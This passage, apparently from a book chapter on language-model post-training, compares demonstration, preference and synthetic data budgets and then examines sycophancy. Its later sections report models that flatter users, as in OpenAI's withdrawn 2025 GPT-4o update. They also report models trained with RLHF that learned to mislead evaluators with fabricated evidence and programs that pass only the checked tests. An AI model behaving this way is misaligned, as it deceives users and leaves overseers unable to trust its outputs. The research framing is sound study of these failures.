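Training on a few thousand examples made the model much better at following instructions and doubled its score on open-ended requests. But it scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero in math, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning on checked answers recovered most of that loss but improved the model only slightly on open-ended requests.

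In stage 3, the base model matched R1-Zero on AIME after supervised fine-tuning alone, which complicates the idea that demonstrations are bad for reasoning. Demonstrations could evidently teach it to reason well if there were hundreds of thousands of them and they included the checking and backtracking that people usually leave out. But producing them required a model that had already learned from checked answers.

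Of the stages that followed the first examples, the last brought the largest gains on open-ended requests. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. DeepSeek had labeled its preference pairs with a judging prompt in Arena-Hard's format, so the gain on Arena-Hard partly reflects training to the same standard. Human votes provide some independent support. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two unnamed models, R1 shared first place a week after its release in a ranking that adjusts for style. That result is for the finished model and does not show how much the last stage contributed.

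These cases suggest that a capable base model can learn to give correct answers without demonstrations when a program can check them. But checking the final answer does not make the solution readable, and it does not work for a letter or a piece of advice. DeepSeek still needed edited examples and preference-based rewards for readability and for tasks like these. A program can check some aspects of readability, and counting words in the wrong language was enough to reduce one of R1-Zero's faults. For tasks such as writing, Guo and colleagues had no reliable reward, so they used human annotation to create demonstrations and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

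### The same division in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with GRPO. It kept the fine-tuning step even in subjects where a program can check the answers, although R1-Zero had shown that a model could skip it. People may not have written the fine-tuning examples, since models had written most of R1's.

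For tasks that are easy to verify, the rewards still came from rules and test cases. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model, which gives each answer a single score, with the policy itself. The policy judged answers using rubrics, or written lists of criteria, and reinforcement learning trained it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek reports that this took "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", because the model could apply its own reasoning to the judging.

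The 2026 pipeline therefore fits the distinction from R1, but uses much less human labeling for tasks where answers cannot be checked automatically. Lee and colleagues had already found that a model could improve by training on its own judgments. Because the same network writes and judges the answers, it may miss its own mistakes. The human annotations and the rubrics are the main protection against this, so their quality matters more as their number falls.

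DeepSeek combined the specialists through on-policy distillation. The final model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward those of the relevant specialist. This is still imitation, but the model learns to continue its own text instead of someone else's. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was trained in a similar sequence. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of outside research notes on its release, the model went through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for nine specialists, then distillation into one model.

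## Experiments that compare kinds of data at a fixed budget

Meta and DeepSeek each settled on one mix of data for one project and also changed many other things, so their results give little guidance on how to spend the next $1,000 on data. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied that question in two papers, using many small training runs with matched budgets and different data. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) divided a budget between demonstrations and preference labels. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) spent equal sums on human preference data and on synthetic preference data, which language models generate and label.

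### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and labels

Raghavendra and colleagues trained models for four tasks, one task at a time:

| Task | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit users' summaries | OpenAI's comparisons of summaries | Win rate against reference summaries |
| Helpfulness | Highest-rated answers in NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets | Highest- and lowest-rated answers in the same datasets | Win rate against answers from Anthropic's test set |
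| Instruction following | Tülu 3 examples with checkable constraints | Tülu 3 pairs of the same kind | Share of constraints met |
| Grade-school math | GPT-4o's solutions, if correct | A small model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | Share of correct answers |

The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments. People wrote only the summarization demonstrations, so the study compares two ways of training on examples much more than it compares human writing with human judging.

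The team mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and repeated the experiments on versions with 1 to 3 billion parameters. To make more than 1,000 training runs practical, it used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. Budgets ran from 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of each budget, and the rest went to preference pairs for DPO, which followed supervised fine-tuning.

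With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, performance improved as the share of preference pairs rose, often up to three quarters of the budget. On summarization, helpfulness and math, 5,000 examples with a quarter in demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters in demonstrations. The two budgets contain similar numbers of pairs (3,750 and 5,000), but the smaller has 1,250 demonstrations and the larger 15,000, so the extra demonstrations seem to have added almost nothing. Meta had reached the same view of demonstrations from a much smaller check. In math, though, even the best split was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

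### Why DPO needs a few demonstrations first

Using only preference pairs usually failed. In the smallest models, applying DPO directly to the base model brought little or no improvement on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model improved at summarization and instruction following once it had enough pairs, but it gained little in math. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. When they replaced 1,000 of the 10,000 preference pairs with demonstrations, math performance rose by 15 to 20%.

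One test question shows the difference. A pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels, which cost $33 and $66, so the boots cost $104. The versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered as follows:

| Training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | "The boots cost $200", with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 |
| 10,000 preference pairs | Numbered lines that repeat the same meaningless sum, with no answer |
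| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 pairs | Clear steps and $104 |

The researchers picked this question as an illustration, but they found the same pattern when they checked 50 answers by hand. DPO alone led the base model to attempt some step-by-step reasoning, but did not teach it the required format or make it much more accurate.

Their explanation is that the base model tends to answer math questions in a word or phrase, and that DPO discourages a policy from moving far from its reference model, here the base model. Lowering $\beta$, which weakens that restraint, improved math performance only slightly, so something else probably contributed.

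Another possible cause is the DPO loss. The math pairs came from a model that had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so both answers in a pair would usually begin with "Step 1:". A shared opening adds the same amount to both log ratios and cancels when the loss subtracts one from the other. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy gives that opening a probability of 1% or 90%, so DPO cannot directly teach it. In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty for the opening is 4.6 at 1% and 0.11 at 90%. A few demonstrations can establish the format, and the model can then learn from the pairs which solutions within that format are better.

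The failure is therefore specific to this setup and does not show that every kind of reinforcement learning needs demonstrations. R1-Zero learned from its own answers, and its reward included points for the right format. Ziegler and colleagues trained base GPT-2 on preference labels alone, and the model only had to produce more often the kind of text it already sometimes produced.

### When demonstrations and labels have different prices

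The results so far are based on equal costs for a demonstration and a preference pair. For their own math data, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration from GPT-4o and $0.0011 per preference judgment. For human work, they took $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration from a 2021 estimate of annotation costs and $0.67 per preference label from Lee and colleagues. By these figures, a human demonstration costs 0.75 to 1.5 times as much as a label, although the paper gives the range as 1 to 2. A long, careful answer like those Meta bought for Llama 2 presumably costs far more than $1.

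The team then recalculated its results for instruction following and math under price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Demonstrations were the better purchase only with small budgets or when they were much cheaper than labels. If good demonstrations cost several times as much as labels, there is a stronger case for buying a few and then switching to labels. Training costs hardly matter at this scale, since an hour on a rented GPU, at $1.75, was enough for 10,000 examples.

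### Human and synthetic labels at equal cost

Lee and colleagues found that human and AI labels work about equally well when there are equally many of them. But AI labels are so much cheaper that a developer with a fixed budget can buy many more of them. Banerjee and colleagues therefore matched the cost instead of the number of labels. They trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on data from six sources. One was HelpSteer3, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected at the chip company NVIDIA and described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Another was Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which derives preferences from votes on Reddit comments.

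| Dataset | Task | Who wrote the answers | Who chose between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general part | Helpfulness | 17 language models | Three to five paid annotators per pair |
| Anthropic's conversations | Helpfulness | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers |
| SHP | Helpfulness | Reddit users | Reddit voters |
| OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons | Summarization | Models and Reddit users | Trained labelers |
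| Synthetic conversations | Helpfulness | Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | Qwen3 32B |
| Synthetic posts | Summarization | Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | Qwen3 32B |

Tülu 3 generated the synthetic data by writing a user's messages in the role of a randomly chosen person, and then two different answers to the last message. Filters removed about half of the results, mostly for unusual length or repetition. Qwen3 judged each remaining pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and the answer it chose more often won. In one pair, the user asks why a film crew might not use every type of lighting in every scene. The winning answer is a single sentence about unwanted shadows, while the losing one is fuller but ends with an irrelevant clause about everyone having needs.

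Each model first went through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then DPO on the pairs. The preferred answers served as the demonstrations, and neither side of the comparison includes answers that a developer paid people to write.

Banerjee and colleagues priced a human example at $1.30, a synthetic helpfulness example at $0.0102 and a synthetic summarization example at $0.0194. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness examples. They tested budgets from $100 to $1,000 for both kinds of data, plus a $13,000 budget for human data, which buys 10,000 examples. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to compare the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the test data, on 2,048 prompts per task.

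### Where synthetic data levels off

With synthetic data, helpfulness improved mostly within the first few hundred dollars, and then the gains leveled off. Between $400 and $1,000, Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Models trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to their untrained level up to $1,000. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen did better with HelpSteer3 than with any amount of synthetic data tested, but Olmo did not.

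The prices nearly determine the low-budget result, because the budget buys at most 769 human examples but thousands of synthetic ones. Raghavendra and colleagues had already found that preference pairs contribute little in sets that small. The $13,000 result is more informative. For two of the three models, 10,000 human examples did better than any amount of synthetic data up to 98,000 examples, so each human example improved helpfulness more than a synthetic one did. Performance was also still rising as human examples were added, and nobody knows where it would have leveled off.

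A rule of thumb in Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the 2026 book on RLHF, suggests why the curves have these shapes. Human labels contain a lot of random noise but little consistent bias, and AI labels are the reverse. In a simple estimate from $n$ labels, the expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $b$ is the bias that all the labels share and $\sigma^2$ is the random noise in one label. More labels reduce only the noise. Suppose, for illustration, that AI labels have a bias of 0.02 and no noise, while human labels have no bias and a $\sigma^2$ of 1. The AI labels' error is then 0.0004 however many there are. The human labels do worse until there are 2,500 of them and better from then on. Real human labels can share a bias too, as Ziegler and colleagues learned when their labelers kept choosing copied sentences.

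On summarization, human data never caught up. Synthetic data brought most of its gain with the first $100. For Llama, its best win rate was 72%, compared with 59% for human data at $13,000. Qwen could already summarize fairly well before any training, and small amounts of human data made it worse:

| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
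| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training on a small dataset disrupts a skill the model already has, and that improving the skill takes more data. Olmo and Llama could barely summarize at the start, so there was little skill to disrupt.

The team divided $13,000 between human and synthetic data, with 95% to 99% going to human data. Synthetic examples are so cheap that 1% of the budget buys about 12,700 conversations, while the other 99% buys 9,900 human examples. On average, almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. On summarization, Llama trained on the mixtures scored between 52% and 56%, lower than with either human or synthetic data alone.

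However, this experiment mixed the data without trying to match each kind to the examples where it is strongest. Lambert describes research in which the best results came from sending the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Banerjee and colleagues also leave open whether a small amount of well-chosen human data would raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping.

### What the judge rewards

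A language model picked the winners, so the results depend on whether it judges as people would. To check, two of the authors each judged 50 of the same comparisons per task, following the judge's instructions:

| Who agrees with whom | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| The two authors | 80% | 60% |
| One author and the judge | 72% | 78% |
| The other author and the judge | 76% | 66% |
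| The judge and a larger language model | 84% | 66% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with the authors nearly as often as they agreed with each other. On summarization, the authors agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. With 50 comparisons, each human figure has a margin of error of 11 to 14 points.

Random mistakes by the judge would only pull all the win rates toward 50%, but a consistent preference for the kind of text that language models produce could give synthetic data a lead where people would see none. To detect such a preference, people would have to compare the best model trained on human data directly with the best one trained on synthetic data, because the judge's overall agreement with people cannot reveal it.

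The summarization prompts may have favored synthetic data. The instructions for labeling the synthetic pairs and for the final judging both cover coherence, accuracy and coverage, in partly identical words. Training on synthetic data therefore pushed the models toward nearly the same written standard that the judge later applied, while OpenAI's labelers in 2020 had followed a different one.

The final judge was also told to fail any summary that was longer than the post or contained duplicated passages. Base models tend to write too much, and across all budgets, models trained on human summaries still averaged 213 tokens, compared with 92 for models trained on synthetic ones. Some of the gap may therefore reflect whether a model had seen enough examples to learn when to stop, rather than whose preferences were better.

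On helpfulness, the synthetic conversations had a similar advantage, because the team had modeled their form and length on Anthropic's dataset, which also supplied the test prompts. HelpSteer3's examples are almost six times as long as Anthropic's. But similarity in form and length cannot fully explain the helpfulness results, because Banerjee and colleagues report that models trained on Anthropic's own data did worse than those trained on HelpSteer3, although an appendix lists Anthropic's data as used only for testing.

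It is also unclear how much of the synthetic data's benefit came from its labels. The preferred answers came from Tülu 3, which had already learned to behave like an assistant, and supervised fine-tuning taught the base models to imitate it. This imitation alone could produce a fast early rise. Win rates for the models before DPO would show how much the labels added.

All three models are small, and the team trained them with LoRA. A stronger generator might do better than an 8-billion-parameter one, and training larger base models on the same data might give different results.

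### What the prices leave out

The $1.30 comes from an older project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 324 American crowdworkers tried to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful replies. According to Banerjee and colleagues, this cost at least $60,000. That is $1.54 for each of about 39,000 conversations, or $1.33 for each of the roughly 45,000 examples in the public dataset. But most of the workers were paid $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and they chose between two replies at every turn. Since most conversations had one to four turns, a single comparison cost roughly $0.40 to $1.90.

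An estimate of $1.30 per example is probably much too low for HelpSteer3. For each example, three to five people read a conversation of about 2,500 characters and two answers of about 1,700 characters each, judged the pair, and wrote a short justification. If each judgment cost $1.30, an example would cost $3.90 to $6.50, and the 10,000 examples in the largest test would cost $39,000 to $65,000 instead of $13,000.

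Lambert puts the price of human preference data in 2026 at $1 or more per example, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, compared with less than $0.01 for feedback from a model such as GPT-4o. Banerjee and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend on the price of human data, but they tested only prices from $1.00 to $1.60. At $10 each, 10,000 examples would cost $100,000. Human data would still overtake synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but at almost eight times the reported budget.

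Nearly all of the price of a synthetic conversation went to Qwen3's 32 votes on each pair. Using a single vote would cut the price to about a twentieth of a cent, but the labels would be less reliable.

That price also covers only the use of the two models, not any human data used to train them. People had written many of Tülu 3's training prompts, and the Chinese company Alibaba had post-trained Qwen3. A developer who downloads the models pays only a cent per example, but somebody had to pay for the earlier data, and the experiment cannot show that synthetic data would work as well without it.

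Small purchases of human data may also be hard to make in practice. Lambert's *Preference Data*, another chapter of the book, gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract with a data company. The company delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early ones for poor quality. Suppliers favor customers that have large budgets or are well known. A team with $400 would have to recruit its own labelers, and a price per label does not include that work.

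Such contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent human preference datasets released with models are in the HelpSteer series. Researchers comparing human and synthetic labels therefore have to work with a few public collections, some of them years old. Leading AI companies still treat their private human data as a competitive advantage. That data may be better than anything Banerjee and colleagues could test, but outsiders cannot check this.

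### Why human datasets differ in reliability

Results vary widely between public datasets. SHP and HelpSteer3 both nominally contain human preferences about helpfulness, but in all three model families, training on SHP made the model worse, while training on HelpSteer3 improved results steadily as the budget grew.

In SHP, one Reddit comment counts as better than another if it has a higher score despite being posted later. The timing condition makes sense because earlier comments have longer to collect votes. But people also vote for jokes and for comments they happen to see, and nobody asked them which comment would be the best reply from an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning on the comments also taught the models to write like forum posts. Banerjee and colleagues tried to clean the data by keeping only four forums with serious questions, such as AskEngineers, taking one pair per post and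 requiring the winner to have more than twice the loser's score, but SHP still gave worse results.

Votes can be a useful signal. LIMA used them to choose answers from Stack Exchange, with good results, but its other filters favored text that already resembled an assistant's reply.

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues gave more than 6,400 annotators written guidelines and had them judge which of two answers was better, and by how much, from "slightly better" to "much better". Annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. The team kept the three closest judgments of each pair and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. For example, if five people gave scores of 2, 2, 3, −1 and −2, where the sign shows which answer they preferred, the team would keep 2, 2 and 3 and record a preference of 2.

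After the team removed outliers and disputed pairs, the remaining judgments agree very well, at 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure therefore overstates how much the annotators originally agreed. The filtering makes the labels more consistent, but it may also discard cases where people legitimately want different things.

Careful collection did not remove the bias toward longer answers. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English parts of HelpSteer3 and another on the multilingual part, whose annotators came from a different company. They tested both on pairs in which one answer contained an error. When both answers were concise, each model preferred the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 60%, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78%. The prompts differed as well as the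 annotators, so the cause of this difference is uncertain.

Policies trained against these reward models ranked in the opposite order. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained with the English reward model scored 87.0, and the one trained with the multilingual reward model scored 69.8. Arena-Hard also uses a language model as its judge, and such judges are known to favor long answers.

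## OpenAI in 2025 and 2026: ratings from users and paid reviewers

Paid annotators are expensive, but users of a popular chatbot rate answers for free when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that used these clicks in training in a new way, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. By 2026, OpenAI was also paying contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, partly to reduce sycophancy.

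### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained its ChatGPT models at the time. Supervised fine-tuning used ideal answers from people or existing models. Reinforcement learning then used several reward signals for whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users liked it. When such signals disagree, their relative weights determine what the model learns.

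The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They included better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI gave no weights, but invented numbers can show how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The primary signal scores a frank answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.0 higher. If the thumbs signal has a share $w$ of the total weight, the frank answer's lead is

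$$0.5(1-w) - 1.0\,w = 0.5 - 1.5\,w$$

The frank answer scores 0.2 higher than the flattering one when $w = 0.2$, but 0.1 lower when $w = 0.4$. Raising $w$ to 0.4 therefore makes training push the model toward flattery, even though neither signal has changed.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it can't show that a franker one would have been better. It also comes from the person whose plan or feelings are at issue, often before any advice has had consequences. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

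According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

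### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update had generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

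The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the model's flattery because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which training had just begun to use as a reward signal. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, training on those clicks makes a model more flattering and also improves its result on that measure. The expert testers' impressions were more useful because they did not depend on the same clicks.

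OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking releases over behavior or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models before release, and change how it uses feedback to favor users' long-term satisfaction.

The thumbs signal probably contributed to the sycophancy, but this is not established. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the signal. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, later tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. Placing a matching user profile directly before the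 message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Researchers suspected that human feedback contributed to sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave more positive feedback on an argument or poem if the user claimed to like it. When users challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

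To find out whether preference labels encourage this, the team took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. The team then predicted the labelers' choices from these features:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

$\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature in labelers' choices. The formula predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Labelers also favored truthful replies. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage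 points, so a reply that agreed with the user might win 56% of comparisons instead of 50%, other things being equal.

In another test, Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and, for each one, compared a reply that agreed with the user's mistake to replies that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing reply, which was the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by a related reward model, while the bare correction gave no explanation. The agreeing reply usually scored below a correction with an explanation, but it still scored higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize.

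When the team used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But some kinds of sycophancy, including biased feedback, increased during reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

The 2023 analysis of labels also left open whether people prefer agreement itself, because users are often correct and a reply that matches their views may be the right one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta therefore had a language model judge both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied this to three sets of human preferences: Anthropic's conversations, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values in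 five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the reply that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

| User's claim | Anthropic's conversations | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
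| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On average, people slightly preferred agreement, and some of that preference was for agreement with valid claims. The bottom row covers mistaken moral claims, where agreement is a problem. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored replies that endorsed these claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored replies that did not. The Meta team suggests that the difference partly reflects what each project asked people to do, since an Arena voter picks a personal favorite and a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values. The prompts, people and models also differed, so the table can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

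Even when labels reward agreement for good reasons, a reward model trained on data in which most users are right may learn the simple rule that agreement is good and apply it to users who are wrong.

### How training enlarges a small preference

A preference of 56% seems too weak to explain a model that flatters almost everyone. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization makes such a preference larger. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and let $p$ be the chance that the reference model agrees. In the notation used earlier, the policy that best trades score against KL penalty changes this chance by

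$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}$$

where $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's agreeing answers, and $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over its correcting answers. Sycophancy increases exactly when the first average is larger.

A 56% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. If every agreeing answer scores 0.24 higher than every correcting one and $\beta = 0.1$, then $m_{\text{agree}}$ is 11 times $m_{\text{correct}}$. A model that initially agreed with the false claim 20% of the time would then agree 73% of the time, but one that initially agreed 0.1% of the time would agree only 1.1% of the time. A model already confident of the facts would therefore become only slightly more sycophantic, at least with a score gap this small.

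The average score can also be misleading, because the exponential gives the highest scores extra weight. Suppose all correcting answers score 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score 0, but the other 5% are so persuasive that they score 2. Agreeing answers are worse on average, and with $\beta = 1$ the rate of agreement falls from 20% to 11%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy concentrates on the few persuasive answers, and the rate rises above 99%. Light training would thus reduce sycophancy and heavy training would increase it. This could be one reason why Sharma and colleagues saw mixed effects in 2023, though they did not test for it. (Real training usually stops well short of the optimum that these figures describe.)

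In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreeing with a user above correcting them, and that this gap predicted which way behavior changed. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level before training. Penalizing only agreement with false claims is difficult because a developer must first know which of a user's beliefs are false.

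Replacing human labels with a model's might not solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that might lead an AI judge to favor sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model against rubrics that either emphasized or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasized rubrics agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect was modest even though the team had picked the values for this purpose. Randomly chosen values produced changes in both directions.

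### Convincing people of wrong answers

A model can gain approval through sycophancy because people prefer agreement. It could also gain approval by making its mistakes harder to detect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this in two tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The team trained one version against a reward model based on human judgments of such arguments, and another against a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, a model wrote programs. A pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

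Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer about stories, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table shows what changed with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Answers that evaluators approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
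| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more accurate. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained story models produced more convincing fabricated evidence, in one case detailed economic statistics, and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote while failing others in the full set. Evaluators spent as much time as before or slightly more, so they had not become careless.

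Later work casts serious doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models in the story task never received the story, so they could score arguments only on whether they sounded right. The policy received only the beginning of each story, which lacked the information needed to answer about 86 to 88% of the questions, so for those questions it could learn to sound right but not to find the correct answer.

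When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions by the end. They then gave both models the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the missing text explains much of the difference but not all.

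The critique also has gaps. It does not repeat the human evaluations, and it retrains the model in only one of the three settings. It reports that training on the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but it does not test what happens without this fault. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators often lack it too, but their paper had not mentioned this. The experiments are best read as showing what can happen when the source of the reward cannot check the truth, and they are poor evidence of how often it happens when the source can.

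Chandna and colleagues accept that models can learn to mislead people to win approval, and say this has already happened in commercial products. They attribute those cases to training on users' feedback, which they consider importantly different from training on paid annotators' judgments.

### Approval and regret

A user may click thumbs-up on an answer that later proves harmful. Mrinank Sharma, first author of the 2023 sycophancy study, also led *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study of 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude and more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

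Severe risks to users' beliefs, values or decisions were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

Risky conversations received above-average approval overall, but approval varied when there were signs of actual harm. It was often well below average when users had sent a message that Claude wrote and the conversation showed that it had gone badly. One typical comment was "I should have listened to my own intuition." But when users had apparently adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, approval stayed above average, and most of them expressed no regret. Users who still hold a false belief have no reason to complain about it, so thumbs ratings can register only harm that users have noticed.

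The team also tested a standard reward model on 360 prompts designed to invite risky answers. Using the model to choose the best of up to 32 answers did not much change how common risky answers were. That is better than one would expect from a model trained on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it offers little protection against them.

These results give only indirect evidence about users' long-term interests. The researchers saw single conversations and could not follow users over time. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

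### Reviewers who read real conversations

Paid reviewers can judge an answer without having a personal stake in it. In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to do this in an effort called Project Lily. The article, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), drew on leaked instruction guides, internal chat channels, real user prompts and an interview with someone who works on them.

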